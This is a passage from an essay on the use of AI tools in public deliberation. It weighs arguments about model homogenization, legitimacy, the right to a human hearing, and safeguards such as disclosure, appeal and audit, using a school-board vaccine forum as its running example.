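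The ban unfortunately excludes people who know a subject well but need help to write about it, but the editors still have a strong case. A model can produce a plausible article in seconds, while a volunteer may need an hour to discover that its sources don't exist. Wikipedia also depends on editors who notice different things, and a thousand articles by one model could all leave out the same things. Language models are trained on Wikipedia, so an error in an article can reappear in a chatbot's answer.

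### Keeping the differences

Using several models is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Two assistants with different roles preserved the variety of ideas in Kumar's experiment, and a mixture of five models with many personas increased it in most of Nguyen's settings. But using different models did little for Habermolt or for Flechtner's mixed groups. Models from different companies seem to share many defaults, so giving models different roles may matter more than choosing them from different companies.

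Another remedy is to have people think before they use AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) recommends protecting "transient diversity", the pool of independent first ideas that groups lose when they converge too early. Nguyen and colleagues found that a first draft isn't enough protection if an AI then rewrites it, so people's original versions have to be kept.

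For numerical estimates, a site can do this by recording everyone's guess before they see the assistant's, then including the assistant's guess in the average as one more guess. In the opening example, averaging the three original guesses with an AI guess of 90 gives 101.25, closer to the truth than either the crowd alone or the crowd that consulted the assistant. The invented numbers favor this method because the crowd's average and the AI's guess were off in opposite directions. Even without that advantage, the method keeps the AI's error from entering the average three times.

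On the vaccine forum, parents could write their own views before the assistant offers any points. The assistant could then post its points once in the open thread, rather than sending them to each parent privately. Parents could still ask a chatbot beforehand.

Groups can also preserve dissent deliberately. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a group's estimates by paying more attention to people who don't follow the crowd. That may work for counting or guessing weights, but on the vaccine forum it could give extra influence to the parents most attached to the claim about autism.

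Zaghouani would build dissent into the group's statement instead. Every draft would have to include at least one minority criticism, and the software would subtract points for "erasure", which means omitting an important objection. For each objection, it would find the most similar clause in the draft, subtract the similarity score from 1, and multiply the result by the objection's importance. If the father's objection has an importance of 1 and the closest clause has a similarity of 0.3, the draft loses 0.7 points. Organisers could give more weight to diversity in early rounds and to agreement later, which would help protect first ideas.

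This untested scoring might count a vague clause as similar to the father's comment even if the clause omits his daughter's reaction. He could challenge the clause, but only if he reads the draft. The forum could avoid relying on him by printing the parents' objections verbatim next to the statement.

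## Should AI take part in public deliberation at all?

A better design might stop an AI tool from losing the father's objection. Some critics would still keep AI out of public deliberation because they think it does harm even when it works as intended. Its defenders reply that keeping it out also does harm, mostly to people who already struggle to be heard.

### Can a large public have a real discussion?

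James Fishkin, who invented Deliberative Polling, described a trilemma. A democracy needs participation by as many people as possible, an equal voice for each of them, and careful discussion, but all three are hard to achieve at once. An election offers participation and equality, but voters may never hear an argument for the other side. An open web forum offers participation and discussion, but organised groups and people with spare time can dominate it. A Deliberative Poll offers equality and discussion, but only to a small sample of people.

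The argument for AI goes like this:

1. A good public decision needs participation, equality and discussion.
2. A large public can't have all three unaided, because nobody can listen to thousands of people.
3. AI can read thousands of contributions and report the result to everyone.
4. So public bodies have a strong reason to use AI.

Tessler and colleagues illustrate the need with the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, experts and advocates argued over the rules through many rounds of consultation. The new formula, which weighs ten factors, won wide praise, but the process took 20 years.

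The third premise is the weak one. If 10,000 people each spoke for one minute, it would take 167 hours to listen to them all. A model can condense their words into two pages, but participants then read the model's summary instead of hearing each other. More people can give their views this way without any more of them taking part in a discussion. Even Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who thinks AI can bring deliberation to the masses, accepts that this only approximates a single shared discussion, as Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) point out in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*.

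An approximation of public deliberation may be worth having, since existing methods are approximations too. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reports that typically only 8% to 13% of the people invited to a citizens' assembly accept. But it also says that much research is still needed before a language model can guarantee equal attention to every statement in a large collection. For now, AI lets more people participate, but with some loss of discussion and an unknown loss of equality.

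### Is leaving AI out neutral?

On most large platforms, engagement ranking already determines which comments people see. Every way of gathering a large public's views depends on somebody's choices. Some people would rather leave public discussion as it is, but refusing to use AI keeps the present choices in place. This suggests that refusing is not neutral, and that people should compare the options by their effects.

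Revel and Pénigaud apply the first part of this argument to familiar methods too. Pollsters decide which questions to ask and which answers to offer. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while an open ballot makes them answer for their choice. The two ballots can give different results, and neither result is obviously the public's real will. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who are much more hostile to AI, agree that bias is inherent in politics.

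The argument rebuts the objection that AI would disturb a discussion nobody had shaped, but it doesn't justify any particular tool. A school board can't excuse a slanted summary by saying that Facebook's feed is slanted too. Some methods are also much easier to inspect than others. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the rules for transferring power must be evident to everyone, and that everyone must know that they are. A language model doesn't meet this standard, unlike a rule such as "one person, one vote".

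### People whom official language keeps out

A more practical argument for using AI is that it could help more people take part. People should be able to influence the decisions that affect them, but many can't understand official language, spare an evening for a meeting or bring themselves to speak at one. If AI can remove some of these obstacles, officials who refuse to use it are choosing to leave out the people it would help.

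*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that develops AI tools for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that 92% to 96% of the sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. In one example, the original sentence gave "life expectancy at birth" in Scotland in 2018-20 as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. The model wrote that boys born in those years were expected to live 77 years and girls 81.

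The new sentence is much easier to read, but it turns a statistic into a forecast. Official figures of this kind are usually calculated by assuming that death rates will stay the same throughout the babies' lives, which few people expect.

Help with writing is riskier than help with reading. Sharoff suggests that models could turn personal stories into the structured arguments that official forums often prefer. The father's comment might become "the medical exemption lacks clear criteria", which sounds more official but leaves out his daughter. Rewriting comments this way also means the board doesn't have to learn to understand plainly worded questions. These are good reasons to show people's own words beside any rewritten version. But a parent who can't read the rule is still better off with an imperfect translation than with none.

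### Who would stay away?

AI may also put people off taking part. Sharoff summarises a survey that asked 1,850 people in Germany to assess AI's usefulness for six of twelve tasks in deliberation. People were less willing to take part in deliberation that AI would help run, and AI sceptics were especially reluctant. Sharoff doesn't give the size of this effect, so it could be anything from a slight reluctance to a serious obstacle.

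The respondents judged the idea of AI assistance, not the output of a working system. Some might change their minds after trying one, since people often preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to a human mediator's when they saw both. But people decide whether to attend before they see any output.

Even modest reluctance to join AI-run discussions could make the participants less representative. Suppose 400 of a district's 1,000 parents distrust AI, and 5% of them join an AI-run discussion, compared with 10% of the others. Parents who distrust AI would then be 40% of all parents but only 20 of the 80 participants, or 25%. If they also tend to distrust the school board, the discussion will under-represent objectors to the vaccine rule. If organisers count the people who join because of translation, they should also count those who stay away because of AI.

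### Citizens answering one another

The deepest objection draws on Habermas's account of good-faith argument. *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) distinguishes communicative action, in which speakers try to reach an understanding and rely on reasons alone, from strategic action, in which a speaker tries to get a result by whatever works, such as a threat or a bribe. A mother who argues in good faith that the board should keep the vaccine rule claims that the facts she relies on are true, that her demand is right and that she means what she says. If a listener challenges these claims, the mother has to give reasons for the first two and show the third by how she behaves.

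Critics can turn this into an argument against AI:

1. A law can fairly bind the people who opposed it only if citizens have answered one another's objections.
2. Answering an objection means standing behind one's words.
3. A language model can't stand behind its words.
4. So a model's words can't help to make a law legitimate.

Revel and Pénigaud support the third premise. They argue that a model can produce plausible reasons for almost anything, but has no consistent position that others can rely on and is not liable for what it says. They admit that people invent justifications too, but people can take responsibility for them.

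In a workshop draft, *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) reaches a similar view by imagining Citibot, a free, publicly owned chatbot that deliberates at least as well as people do. He argues that Citibot still couldn't be a citizen's partner in democratic deliberation, because no citizen could have been born in its position and no court can punish it. A citizen can also close the app, but can't so easily get away from an infuriating neighbour.

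These points show why a chatbot shouldn't have a vote or a seat on a citizens' panel, but they don't support the conclusion about its words. An epidemiologist who writes to the school board from another country isn't subject to the board's authority either, and the board should still consider what she says. People can adopt an argument from her, a book or a chatbot and take responsibility for it themselves. Pressly accepts that AI may bring real gains in collecting and analysing citizens' views.

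Habermas's later "two-track" model of politics leaves room for AI to take part. On the first track, people discover problems and reasons through informal discussion in cafés, associations and online. On the second, parliaments, courts and agencies turn public opinion into binding decisions and have to justify them. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries on the first track to suggest directions, but would never let them bind anyone. This is a sensible limit on the summaries' formal authority, but a summary can still settle a question if it is the only thing legislators read.

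### Does anyone have a right to a human hearing?

A person may have a claim against the institution that decides their case, as well as against fellow citizens. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, a machine's decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it is correct. The paper's reason is that respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for such a decision, and a machine isn't one. In Penn Today's *The right to human empathy in an automated state*, the law professor Cary Coglianese also argues that people facing life-altering decisions deserve to have real people listen to them, though he thinks well-planned automation could make government more humane.

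The legal scholar Aziz Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a better one, whether a person or a machine makes it. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and argues that people should be able to demand automation where it outperforms humans. Human decisions don't always come with clear reasons either, and Frazier and Cox (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how judges struggle to explain theirs when they are unsure what they ought to do.

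Suppose 1,000 families qualify for a medical exemption from the vaccine rule. A human panel would wrongly refuse 50 of them, and a program would wrongly refuse 10. Insisting on the panel would wrongly deny exemptions to 40 more families, which is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of a hearing. But the district could let the program grant exemptions, so that most families get a quick answer, and send each proposed refusal to an official who must give the family a hearing before deciding.

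The right is therefore limited. Nobody can reasonably demand that every legislator read their letter about a general rule. The father has a stronger claim when he asks whether his daughter will lose her place on the swimming team, because the answer is a decision about one child.

### Tools in place of politics

Oleart and Palomo Hernández object to using AI in public deliberation, even if the tools worked perfectly. They argue that deliberation fails mainly because some groups lack power and organisations to act for them. In their view, using AI tools treats the failure as a technical problem, such as how to include more participants or moderate faster, and so draws attention away from politics. They call this "technosolutionism" and conclude that it harms democracy.

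Oleart and Palomo Hernández draw their evidence from the European Citizens' Panels, at which randomly selected people make recommendations to the EU. For a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, the organisers gave participants headsets so they could meet as avatars in a virtual version of the European Commission. The researchers, who observed the panel, report that this added nothing useful and created obstacles for older and less technically confident people. The participants held almost the whole online session by ordinary video call. For another panel, the organisers used an image generator to create portraits of people whom a policy might affect. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panels.

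The portraits are a telling example, but they don't show that AI tools generally divert effort from politics. A trade union or a parents' campaign can also use a translation program, and even Oleart and Palomo Hernández welcome technology that workers own. Much of their complaint would also apply to a citizens' assembly that used only pens and paper. The objection is most convincing when an institution offers a tool in place of something people have asked for. Several parents on the vaccine forum wanted a public meeting, and an AI summary of their 300 comments would not give them one.

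### Habits and owners

Pressly also worries that people who get used to arguing with chatbots, which never show impatience, may find their neighbours slow and irritating and get less practice at putting up with them. They may also lose the ability to weigh arguments if a chatbot does it for them. He cites an MIT study in which students who used a language model for essays became less inclined to evaluate its output critically. He considers such dangers highly plausible but unlikely to be catastrophic.

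Essay writing is only a rough guide to public argument, and the effect surely depends on what the AI replaces. A parent who can't write in English still practices arguing when a program translates her comment, but a fluent writer who lets a program compose all her replies probably loses that practice. AI can also give people practice, as a chatbot did by questioning participants before a group discussion, but Pressly's concern is habits that form over years.

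A more immediate problem is that a few companies own most of the leading models, so they could influence public debate through small choices of wording in thousands of summaries. Oleart and Palomo Hernández note that Landemore, who advised an OpenAI programme on democratic input, has herself said that such companies' incentives conflict with the common good.

Human staff can steer a discussion too. At the European panels, the organisers' team analysed the discussions and put together the proposals that participants voted on. But one company's model could have the same bias in every town. Public ownership would remove the company's influence, though governments can also have an interest in the outcome. Pressly makes Citibot publicly owned to show which objections would remain.

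### Three uses with different authority

Translating a comment gives AI very little authority. The writer is still the speaker and can explain what they meant, and anyone who knows both languages can check the result. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, observes that people know much better how to evaluate a translation than a summary of a political debate. Mistakes can still do harm, as when a program translates "my son reacted badly to the injection" as "my son behaved badly at the injection" and the board misses a medical problem. Most of the objections are much weaker if the forum labels the translation, shows the original beside it and lets the writer correct it.

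Summarising 10,000 submissions for a legislature gives AI more influence, because the summary may be all that legislators see. AI would save time and money, but people could do the work. At two minutes each, reading every submission would take 333 hours, or about a week for ten staff. Staff who have read the submissions can also answer a legislator's questions about them and may remember an unusual one.

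Reber's point about evaluation matters more here. If 6,000 of the submissions were copies of one campaign letter, a summary could stress how many people signed it or list its argument once among many others. Both summaries would be accurate, but they would give legislators very different impressions.

Staff could check the summary by reading a random sample of 300 submissions, which would take about ten hours. If the summary left out an argument that 100 people had made, the sample would have about a 95% chance of containing it, compared with about 14% if only five people had made it. A checked summary is therefore a reasonable guide to widespread opinions but a poor way to find the one parent who noticed a problem everyone else missed. Publishing the submissions, with links from each claim in the summary to its sources, would at least let that parent see whether the summary had left out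 their point.

AI is hardest to justify when it drafts the final recommendation. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, notes that judges and legislators now openly acknowledge using AI to draft opinions and shape statutes. He calls problems such as accuracy and transparency "easy" because people can at least imagine solving them. The "hard" problem is whether law that AI substantially shapes can have the legitimacy of law that people make.

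Human approval of AI drafts may be only a formality. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes the "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for the position of workers who take the blame when an automated system fails. A citizens' panel that received a polished AI draft an hour before voting would be in a similar position, because it would be responsible for a recommendation it had little chance to change.

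Politicians have long relied on officials to draft their texts, so using someone else's words can't be wrong in itself. But a minister can ask why a clause is there and hold the official to the answer. A panel that uses AI should therefore agree on its conclusions and reasons before the model writes anything, and members who vote for the text should be able to defend it without the model's help. If the model chooses the recommendation, there may be nobody who can answer objections from the people who lose.

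### What safeguards can and can't do

Six safeguards come up repeatedly in these debates. Each helps with some objections and has its own weakness.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People know which words came from a model | It may put sceptics off |
| Consent | Nobody has to use the AI | The resulting law still binds people who refused |
| Appeal | People can correct a mistranslation or restore a missing objection | They first have to notice the error |
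| Public audit | Outsiders can look for bias and omissions | Rare omissions are hard to find |
| Exit to a human | People can get a hearing | It fails if the wait is long or the human has no power |
| Plural ownership | No single company controls every summary | Different companies' models share many habits |

Consent is difficult because people who refuse the assistant are still subject to the vaccine rule. They need another way to contribute that counts just as much, such as a letter that an official reads. This would also give some AI sceptics a reason to take part.

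A forum can formally let people switch from an AI to a human and still make that option useless in practice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a bill that would make large businesses disclose their customer-service chatbots and give customers timely access to a person. The committee noted that customers who can bypass a chatbot often spend a painfully long time on hold. Levesque (2024) describes a related problem, "analog privilege", in which elites escape AI systems that in theory apply to everyone. If well-connected parents could phone a board member while everyone else had to talk to the assistant, access to a human would make the forum less equal.

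No combination of these safeguards makes a model answerable in Habermas's sense. If the model's role is disclosed, the losing side will know that a model chose the recommendation, but they still won't have a fellow citizen who will defend the choice. The only remedy is to have people choose the recommendation. The safeguards also don't prevent a loss of civic skill, and might speed it up, because people would have more reason to rely on a tool that auditors had approved.

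They also would not stop an institution from using AI to avoid a political demand. The school board could disclose that it uses the assistant, allow appeals, publish every audit and still not hold the public meeting. The parents would have to keep pressing for the meeting or elect a different board.
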